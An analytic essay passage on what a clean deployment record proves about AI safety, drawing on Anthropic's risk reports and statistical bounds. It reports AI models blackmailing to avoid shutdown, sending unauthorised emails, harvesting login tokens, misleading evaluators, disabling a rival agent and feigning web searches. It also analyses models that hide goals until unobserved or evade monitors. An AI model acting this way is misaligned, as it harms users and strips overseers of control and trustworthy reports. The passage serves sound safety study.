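Anthropic infers that its process "tends to produce models that lack dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have them. Because this is a claim about a process, the sample size is the number of earlier models, not the number of their sessions. The claim is also narrower than a claim of safety, since a model without any hidden goal can still do harm through recklessness. Anthropic says that in the four incidents in its hacking evaluations, the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

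This argument has always been one of several. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on Claude Opus 4's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring. It warned that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially. The table shows how Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models since then.

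| Date | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | low |

Anthropic's evidence for the first step, hiding, came from tests in which it asked models to misbehave secretly. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless task and a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its reasoning. According to the pilot report, better prompting might have improved the results of such tests.

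Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, as earlier models had been. The pilot report argues that if Opus 4 had been faking this, models would have had to go quickly from real unreliability to high reliability, along with the skill and desire to hide it. This argument also assumes continuity, so it is good when abilities grow gradually but weaker when they jump.

The second step depends on people noticing warning signs. The pilot report includes a case where they did. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Opus 4 had looked encouraging, but after release the company found that the model tended to affirm a user's delusions late in long conversations, although it usually countered them early on. Post-release study can therefore find a trait that testing missed, at least when the trait is common enough to show up in simulated conversations.

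The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar case. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Monitoring caught the behaviour, which supports the second step. However, the pilot report took assurance from the release of earlier models "without clear shifts in behavior from testing to deployment", and the shift in Mythos Preview undermines that premise.

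Two discoveries have since weakened the third step. One is the set of incidents in Anthropic's evaluations. When Anthropic reported in April that it had seen no warning signs in past models, it already had the transcript of the January incident with an early Opus 4.6. The incident happened in a test and showed no hidden goal, so it does not contradict the April report, but it shows that the record of a serious act can go unread in the logs for months.

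The other discovery was a gap in Anthropic's logging. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff was active from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. It switched off the filters against help with biological weapons and the logging that fed Anthropic's monitoring. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations with the setting on. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 conversations, more than half of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use.

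The gap concerned misuse by people, and the search afterwards was reassuring. But the gap lasted the whole time Anthropic was writing the October and February reports, and Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems exist. The February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic has treated similarity, the fourth step, as a matter of degree. The pilot report covered the later Claude Opus 4.1, which was similar enough in capabilities and risk, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were not. Anthropic had also seen early signs that those two models could recognise tests, which it expected to complicate later assessments.

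Even neighbouring models differed somewhat. In contrived emergencies, Opus 4 was more likely than its predecessors to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, and more willing to take drastic steps on its own initiative. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* lists behaviours that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6, including sending unauthorised emails to complete a task and aggressively collecting login tokens during internal use. These differences show that h is below one, but testers and monitors saw them, which fits Anthropic's view that models of that generation were not good at hiding their behaviour.

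Anthropic said that it gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the step from Opus 4.6 was larger than the steps between earlier releases. It argued that a valid case remained because the parts of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than the model's capabilities, though the public version of the argument redacts some of the reasoning. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, however, and warned that the results might not generalise to a much more capable model. The later experiment with 80 flawed environments shows that a change in training data can produce severe misbehaviour, though ITmedia's summary does not describe the behaviour as subtle.

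More large steps may follow. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A faster pace doesn't necessarily make each release more different from the last, since a developer can also release more often, but it shortens the time for which any statement about "similar models" stays true.

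The four steps also share a weakness. Anthropic's February report used experience with prior models to support its first main claim, about what to expect of Opus 4.6. An appendix then used continuity again to argue that the model was not deceiving its evaluators, that it would behave in use as it had in tests, and that Anthropic could trust its automated monitoring tools. If the new model differs from its predecessors in a way that matters, all four arguments weaken together. Counting them as separate pieces of evidence is the same mistake as counting sessions with a common cause as independent.

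### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated alignment risk as very low in its June system card for Mythos 5, and corrected a summary that had mistakenly said "low". In its August report, it raised the rating to low, citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures about its hacking evaluations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* also points to behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and it shut down a rival when several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources.

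If the rise came from the record alone, it is larger than a single word suggests. By the formula for fresh draws, one bad model among eleven changes the estimate of q far more than one more good model does. But Anthropic lost confidence in its knowledge of how its models behave, and did not conclude that Mythos 5 had dangerous hidden goals. That loss of confidence makes every earlier statement that nobody had seen anything wrong weaker evidence.

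Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal documents. According to iXBT, the model called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, found the report a moderately positive surprise, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders have to make a similar assumption about any clean record a company keeps on itself.

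### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to nonpublic material. For the pilot, it received the unredacted text, written answers and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and it interviewed key employees. For the Opus 4.6 report, according to METR (2026), it read five passages that Anthropic had redacted, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also drew on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

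In that review, METR cited Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence of low risk. That record came from the same model that METR was reviewing. But like Anthropic's transcript scans, those weeks are weak evidence about rare situations. When METR published its review in March, nobody had yet found the January incident.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February risk report and the review cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to the next model, Mythos Preview. This limit is stricter than a time limit such as DeepMind's four months, because the claim ends as soon as a more capable model appears. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the risk report's methodology in October but still affirmed that the risk was low. An assessor can consistently hold both views if its conclusion rests on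 other evidence, such as its own tests. In that case, the shared conclusion gives the continuity argument less support than it seems to.

### A model that waits

The steps so far assume that a dangerous model would sooner or later cause an incident. Suppose instead that a model has a dangerous goal and acts on it only when it expects not to be caught. While the record is being collected, it behaves exactly like a safe model, so the record would be clean whether the model was safe or dangerous.

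Anthropic has raised this objection itself. In the pilot report, it conceded that a misaligned model might not yet have met a situation in which acting made sense, but judged that this would require "implausibly strong situational awareness" from the models it had then. In the April update, Anthropic described a model that decides it cannot risk being caught, and so does nothing or does only things that will go unnoticed for months. Anthropic argued that models up to Opus 4.6 were too poor at concealment to follow such a plan without some failure along the way that would have exposed them.

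This reply is a claim about one probability. Let s be the chance that a waiting model would have slipped during the record and that someone would have noticed. If a safe model always produces a clean record, then a clean record is

1/(1 − s)

times as probable under the hypothesis of a safe model as under the hypothesis of a waiting one. This is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the record should multiply the odds that the model is safe. An assessor who gave a waiting model a 5% probability beforehand would revise it as follows.

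| Chance of a noticed slip, s | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a waiting model after the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.05% |

Without the slip, the record has no weight at all. The number of sessions matters only through its effect on s.

Heavy use does not necessarily push s close to 1, because all the sessions share one model, and its skill at concealment affects every session. If each session carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a noticed slip, the invented assistant's 3,000,000 sessions would give s = 95%. But if there is a 10% chance that a waiting model is good enough never to slip, s cannot exceed 90% and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many sessions there are. For a clumsy model, a developer might argue that this chance is 1%, which would raise the ceiling on the ratio to 100. A more capable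 successor is more likely never to slip, so its ceiling is lower and the same length of clean record is weaker evidence.

The value of s also depends on whether a slip would be noticed. The four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations went unnoticed at first, although the models involved made no apparent effort to hide what they were doing. A developer who has searched old transcripts, as Anthropic then did, can claim a higher s than one who has only waited for complaints, provided that the search would detect a slip.

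Anthropic has tested its auditors on models that researchers trained to misbehave in subtle ways. According to the pilot report, the methods used in its alignment audit caught the problem in both exercises Anthropic had run by then. Two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 22%, which would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The true rate may be much higher, but two exercises are too few to establish that. Models trained to be misaligned may also hide it less well than a model that arrived at its goals by itself.

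Tests can mislead in the same way as a clean record. In the pilot report, Opus 4 showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the simulated conversations, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour when it did. But a model waiting for a chance to misbehave would also behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in those conversations doesn't distinguish it from a trustworthy model. The best evidence for telling them apart does not depend on the model's choices. Anthropic cites some, including limited study of the models' internal workings, though the pilot report had made no significant use of such methods.

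The earlier models matter because they were worse at hiding. If the training process tended to produce models that wait to misbehave, some of the earlier ones should have revealed themselves. Ten clean predecessors put an upper limit of 26% on q, the chance of a bad model, only if every bad model would have revealed itself. If each bad model had only a chance s of doing so, the ten clean records limit q × s, rather than q, to 26%. When s is 50%, q can be as high as 52%, and when s is 26% or less, the ten models put no limit on q.

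This is the strongest part of Anthropic's reply, since it makes the weakness of past models an advantage. The argument works for a flaw that was present all along, but not for a disposition that appears only when a model becomes capable enough to see that waiting serves its goals. Suppose an assessor gives a 4% probability to a process in which every model has been waiting, 1% to one in which waiting starts with the new model, and 95% to neither. If each of ten predecessors would have had an independent 50% chance of a noticed slip while waiting, their clean records are 1,024 times as probable if none was waiting as if all were. The probability that the successor is waiting falls from 5% to about 1%. Ten more clean predecessors would barely lower it, because nearly all of that 1% is the possibility that waiting starts with this model.

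## What a clean record still supports

A clean record supports a claim about the sessions that have already happened, and that claim needs neither independence nor stationarity. Any claim about the future needs more than the record, which cannot show that next month's users will resemble last month's or that the model isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

### A bound on the past

The zero-failure bound multiplied the same factor, 1 − p, once for every session. We can instead give each session its own failure probability, p_t, which is the chance that session t is an incident given everything that happened before it. That history includes the outcomes of all earlier sessions, updates to the system, changes in who uses it and any jailbreak posted on a forum. The value of p_t can change in any way from one session to the next.

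Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and, before each session, stakes everything at fair odds on that session being clean. A clean session multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p_t), and an incident loses all of it. The average result of each bet is

(1 − p_t) · 1/(1 − p_t) + p_t · 0 = 1

so each bet leaves the gambler with the same amount on average, and the expected sum after n sessions is still £1. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. After a clean record, the gambler has never lost, and holds the product of all the factors 1/(1 − p_t). With at most a 5% chance of error, that product is therefore below 20. Taking logarithms, the sum of the terms −ln(1 − p_t) is below ln 20, or about 3. Since −ln(1 − p_t) is never smaller than p_t,

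p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n < 3

and the average p_t is below 3/n. More exactly, the chance of getting a clean record while the average is 3/n or more is at most 5%. A stronger form of Markov's inequality, due to Ville, limits the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches £20 to the same 5%, so the developer can quote the limit every day.

For the invented assistant, the average is again at most one in a million, as it was for sessions with different but independent risks. This proof also covers attackers who study earlier replies, users who grow careless after a good month, and agents that pass messages to one another. Sessions can overlap, because the developer can number them in any fixed order, such as by starting time. The proof still assumes that people notice incidents.

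The bound holds so generally because p_t is the risk at one moment, not a fixed property of the assistant. For the same reason, the developer can't carry it forward to day 101. A model that waits satisfies the bound easily, since its p_t was close to zero on every day it waited. The claim is useful to an insurer, or to an inquiry into whether the release was reckless, because both need to know what risk people ran during those hundred days.

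### Why bad days are still possible

In the trigger model, the same clean record allowed a failure probability of 3 in 1,000. This is consistent with an average of one in a million because the probability is that high only at the start of each day. Suppose that each day has a 3% chance of a trigger that makes a tenth of the day's sessions fail. The first session of the morning then has p_t = 0.3%. Each clean session makes a trigger less likely, because a trigger day would probably produce a failure early on. After 44 clean sessions, the chance that today is a trigger day has fallen from 3% to about 0.03%, and for nearly all of the remaining sessions p_t is practically zero. The values of p_t add up to about 0.03 over one clean day and about 3 over 100 clean days. Divided by the number of sessions in the record, that total gives an average of one in a million.

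At the start of day 101, the chance of a trigger that day is again 3%, and the expected number of incidents is 90. A developer who multiplies the past average by 30,000 sessions gets 0.03, which is the correct chance of at least one incident but 3,000 times too low as the expected number of incidents. The bound limits how often triggers occur, but not how many incidents follow each one. The Klotz model has the same limitation.

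### Predicting the next sessions

Exchangeability is one reason to expect later sessions to resemble earlier ones. If past and future sessions are exchangeable and the assessor starts with a uniform prior on p, the chance of n clean sessions is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean sessions is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more sessions will be clean after n clean ones:

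(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the invented assistant this is 99% for the next day and 91% for the next ten days.

A version of this result needs no prior. Suppose exactly one of the n + m sessions has an incident. Each session is equally likely to be that one, so the incident falls among the last m with probability m/(n + m). Several incidents are even less likely to all fall among the last m. The chance that the first n sessions are clean and the next m include an incident is therefore at most m/(n + m), or 1 in 101 for the assistant's next day. Like the zero-failure bound, this figure describes the procedure over many uses.

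When a trigger can affect a whole day, sessions are no longer exchangeable, but days may be. After 100 clean days, the formula gives day 101 a 101/102 chance of being clean, which is also 99%. The two answers agree because both depend on the length of the future period relative to the record, which is one hundredth in each case. But the expected number of incidents on day 101 is about 0.01 if sessions are independent, and about 29 if every trigger day brings 3,000 incidents. A developer can therefore be more confident about whether the next day will be clean than about how many incidents it will have if it isn't.

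### Extending confidence in short steps

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask the same kind of question about self-driving cars. They argue that the real concern is whether a given period of operation will pass without an accident, and that the failure probability is only a step in that calculation. Their method extends a 2013 result by Strigini and Povyakalo, and it replaces the uniform prior with a single belief, the probability z that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would survive the record, and let the future period be k times as long as the record. If a faulty system has one definite failure probability, the chance that the future period is clean is

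[z + (1 − z) · x^(1+k)] / [z + (1 − z) · x]

The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that makes this chance lowest. With z = 90% and k = 5, that value is about 69%, and the resulting chance is 94%. For the invented assistant, this x corresponds to a system that fails about once in eight million sessions. Such a system would have about a 69% chance of 100 clean days but only an 11% chance of 600.

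Bishop and colleagues call the longest period that meets the desired confidence the *confidence horizon*. They calculated the z that different horizons require, and the table converts some of their results to the assistant's 100-day record.

| Future period | Multiple of the record, k | z needed for 95% confidence | z needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.04 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 days | 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
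| 100 days | 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 500 days | 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 27 years | 100 | 95% | 99% |

An assessor can be 95% sure of the next 27 years only if they were already 95% sure at the start, so the record adds almost nothing over that horizon. It adds much more over four days, where an assessor who was only 7% sure at the start can reach 95%. This favors extending a commitment in short steps. A developer who was 50% sure at the start can commit to 20 more days after 100 clean ones, and if those are clean, to another 24.

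The risk of successive steps adds up, though. Five steps of this kind take the assistant to day 249, and the chance that all five are clean may be as low as 78%. Short steps limit the risk the developer accepts at each decision and leave time to gather other evidence before the next one.

Higher traffic shortens the horizon in calendar time. If the assistant's traffic doubles on day 101, the 20 days become 10. For a fleet that grows by the same number of cars every month, the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period, so k = 5 gives 1.45 times the past period rather than five times. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a factory quadruples its output after five years. The horizon drops immediately from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more years to recover. The developer controls the pace of expansion and can set it so that the horizon stays long enough to react.

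The method also requires believing that an AI model may have no faults, which few people could believe. Bishop and colleagues offer a weaker belief, that the failure probability is too small to matter over the period in question. Suppose the developer is 50% sure that the assistant fails at most once in 100 million sessions. It would then have at most a 0.6% chance of an incident in the next 20 days, which lowers the confidence from 95% to about 94%. As use grows, a failure rate of one in 100 million stops being negligible, and the developer needs new evidence for a lower rate.

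Any such belief can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking.

A single accident removes all the confidence the method provides, because it refutes the belief that the system is faultless. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response early on. They don't think the method suits the later life of a large fleet, because even acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. The method also requires the system and its use to stay the same. They expect a self-driving crane in a factory to meet that condition, but not consumer cars under rapid development, which a chat assistant resembles more closely. For those cars,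 the calculation holds only between upgrades unless the developer can show that each upgrade is no less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that combines operation from before a change with prior confidence in a fault-free system, which helps most when there is little data from after the change.

### Putting a limit on drift

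A developer who doesn't believe the future will match the past can instead state how far the two may differ. Suppose p_t can rise by at most one in 10 million per day. The bound on the past also covers any part of the record, so the average of p_t over the last L days is at most 3/(30,000 · L). Tomorrow's p_t can exceed that average by at most (L + 1)/2 daily rises. A longer window tightens the bound on the average but allows more drift. The limit for tomorrow is lowest, at 4.5 in a million, when the window is about 45 days.

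| Largest daily rise in p_t | Days of record to use | Limit on p_t tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | all 100 | 1.5 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 45 | 4.5 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 15 in a million |

The drift limit has to hold for p_t itself, which reaches 10% on a trigger day. A developer who assumes slow drift is therefore also assuming that no common cause will arrive suddenly. The clean record is no evidence for that, so the limit needs a mechanism that enforces it.

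*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a sealed datacentre. The developer trains the agent through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a judge that simulates human judgement picks the winner. If training succeeds, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases. A separate step of the safety case is the claim that this share will not drift past a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use. To support that claim, the developer puts every answer and action through debate and retrains the agent at regular intervals under the same rules.

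This approach lets the system change in order to hold the error rate steady. Because the weights keep changing, a clean record would be evidence about the whole cycle of checking and retraining rather than any one version. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training to avoid having some behaviour reinforced.

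The drift limit also works only where a single mistake can do limited harm. If one bad decision can cost at most £1,000 and retraining follows every 100 decisions, losses cannot exceed £100,000 before the developer can correct the agent. But retraining comes too late if one decision can cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that this step of their argument fails in high-stakes settings, which would instead need guarantees that the agent is not merely pretending to be honest. Most of the incidents for which developers want one-in-a-million claims are high-stakes.

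### Frozen versions and comparison groups

Some practices make the standard assumptions closer to true. The simplest is to freeze a version, as the proven-in-use rules of older industries encourage. A frozen system can build up a record of any length, but it also keeps its known defects and gives attackers longer to study it. As a compromise, the developer can keep the old version running for some customers while others move to the new one. The old version's record then keeps growing, and the developer can return to it if needed.

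Freezing a model does not stop its use from changing, so the developer also needs to log each session's kind of use, model version and scaffold, and whether a person reviewed the work. The developer can then calculate a bound on the failure rate for a new mix of sessions. Without this log, 3,000,000 clean sessions support only a bound on the average failure rate over the mix that was observed.

Customers still on the old version can also serve as a comparison group. If the developer assigns customers to versions at random, a change in the mix of use or a jailbreak that works on both versions affects both groups alike. A difference between the groups is then evidence that the update caused it. Randomizing by customer is better than randomizing by session, because memory and habits carry over between sessions.

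A comparison group helps most with rare incidents when the new version has a small share of traffic. If 1% of customers have the new version, the two versions are equally safe, and sessions are independent, the first incident has only a 1% chance of occurring among those customers. One incident there, with none in the other 99% of traffic, is therefore good evidence against the new version. Seeing no incidents there means little, because so few sessions use the new version. Comparing rates of more common failures can take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 sessions to two, the developer needs about 23,500 sessions in each group, which takes 78 days with a 1% share.

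Random assignment doesn't give a reliable comparison if the groups can affect each other. For example, agents on the new version might write to files or message boards that agents on the old version read. Both groups could then start to fail, which would shrink the difference between them.

A small release can also reveal kinds of failure that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used those failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

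### Replaying past traffic

A developer can also run old requests through a new version before releasing it. OpenAI described an early form of this, called *production evaluations*, in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues develop it further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools or producing disallowed sexual content. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business, API and coding traffic.

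Replay makes the replies independent by design, because the developer fixes the requests and runs each one separately. If the invented assistant's developer replays all 3,000,000 recorded sessions on a new version and finds no incidents, the new version's average failure probability on those requests is at most one in a million. The developer gets this result without waiting 100 days, but it covers only failures that show up in the next reply and only common causes that were already present in the old requests.

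Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with what happened after release. For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive releases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the results, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So replay is most useful when rates are about to change and the old model's record is a poor guide.

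The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11 per 100,000, would have been a better guess. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked mattered less, at least between these releases.

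Williams and colleagues' data also bear on stationarity. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between one release and the next, though the largest changes came with new releases. They acknowledge that system prompt updates confound this comparison, but an unannounced update also gives anyone relying on the record another reason to doubt that the rate stayed constant.

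Replay has a further advantage if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but at least 98.9% of the material in every conventional set of tests. A replayed conversation therefore gives such a model few clues that it isn't real. Agent work is harder to replay because the tools have to respond, and letting the new model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it initially chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, among other help,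 the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 replies from live traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They chose the replies at random, so the draws were independent even if the sessions were correlated. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. A kind that common would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten such kinds brings the total risk of error to 5%.

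The zero-failure bound for the same sample is one in 233,000, nearly seven times lower. The looser figure is more defensible because it doesn't assume that the audit catches every case. It still assumes that the audit would catch any kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit detected in hindsight. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million.

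Outside auditors don't have access to OpenAI's traffic. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An outsider can therefore make a rough check, at least of OpenAI's chat models.

### Alarms for rising risk

All these methods give an answer at one moment, and the assumptions can fail the next day. A developer can keep checking, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data, so repeating one every day makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows continuous checking. The developer measures the model's error rate on labelled examples and calculates an upper limit for it.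 As the model runs, the developer keeps updating a lower limit on its error rate in use. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the true rise never exceeds the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

The test tracks the error rate, not the inputs, so harmless changes in use do not trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on several kinds of distorted ones. Only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger the alarm, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the distortions. In a second experiment with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

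The method allows the error rate to drift if the observations are independent, but it then tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. If a failure occurs in 1% of sessions for 100 days and then in 2%, the average reaches 1.5% only after another 100 days. Starting a new test at every observation, and raising an alarm when any of the tests detects a change, shortens the delay but eventually produces false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. For the invented assistant to go 100 days between false alarms, δ would have to be about one in three million. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to deployed models and finds that, on average, it detects larger rises in risk sooner.

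For rare incidents, the developer can get a faster alarm by specifying which two failure rates it wants to distinguish. Suppose it worries that an update has raised the failure probability from one in a million to one in 100,000. The developer sets a score to 1 on the day of the update, multiplies it by 10 for each incident and by about 0.76 for each day's traffic, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the probability never exceeds one in a million, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by the same reasoning as for the gambler. If the update did raise the probability tenfold, there is a 53% chance of two incidents in just under six days, which is enough to raise the alarm.

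Such an alarm limits the damage from frequent or moderate failures, but it can't prevent the first incidents. If even one is unacceptable, the developer has to monitor something milder and more common, such as attempts that a filter blocked. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also requires the true outcomes of at least some predictions, though these can arrive late, so a failure that nobody recognises cannot trigger the alarm.

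### Claims in order of strength

The table lists what the invented assistant's developer could claim after 100 clean days, from weakest to strongest. Probability limits are at 95% confidence. Every row after the first also assumes that people notice incidents.

| Claim | Further assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody found an incident in 3,000,000 sessions | The count is accurate | A report that the count left out |
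| The chance of an incident in those sessions averaged at most one in a million | None | A search of the logs that finds missed incidents |
| Tomorrow has a 99% chance of being clean | Tomorrow is exchangeable with past days; uniform prior | An update, or a new kind of use |
| The next 20 days have a 95% chance of being clean | Same system, use and traffic; sessions independent; 50% prior belief that the system is faultless | One incident |
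| Tomorrow's failure probability is at most 4.5 in a million | p_t rises by at most one in 10 million a day | A sudden common cause |
| This version will fail in at most one in a million sessions from now on | Independent sessions, constant mix of use, and a fixed system | Near misses that arrive in bursts, a shift in use, or any change to the system |
| It will fail in at most 1 in 20,000 sessions if agentic use grows from 1% to half | Independent sessions; fixed system; each kind of use keeps one failure probability | Failures concentrated in one part of agentic use, or a kind of use that the record lacks |
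| An updated version will fail in at most 11 in a million sessions | As for this version, and the update changes at most one session in 100,000 | Changed behaviour in sessions that the update should not affect |
| A successor model will be no worse | The training process is similar enough, and earlier models would have revealed any serious flaw | A bad model from the same process, signs that models conceal their behaviour, or a large change in training |
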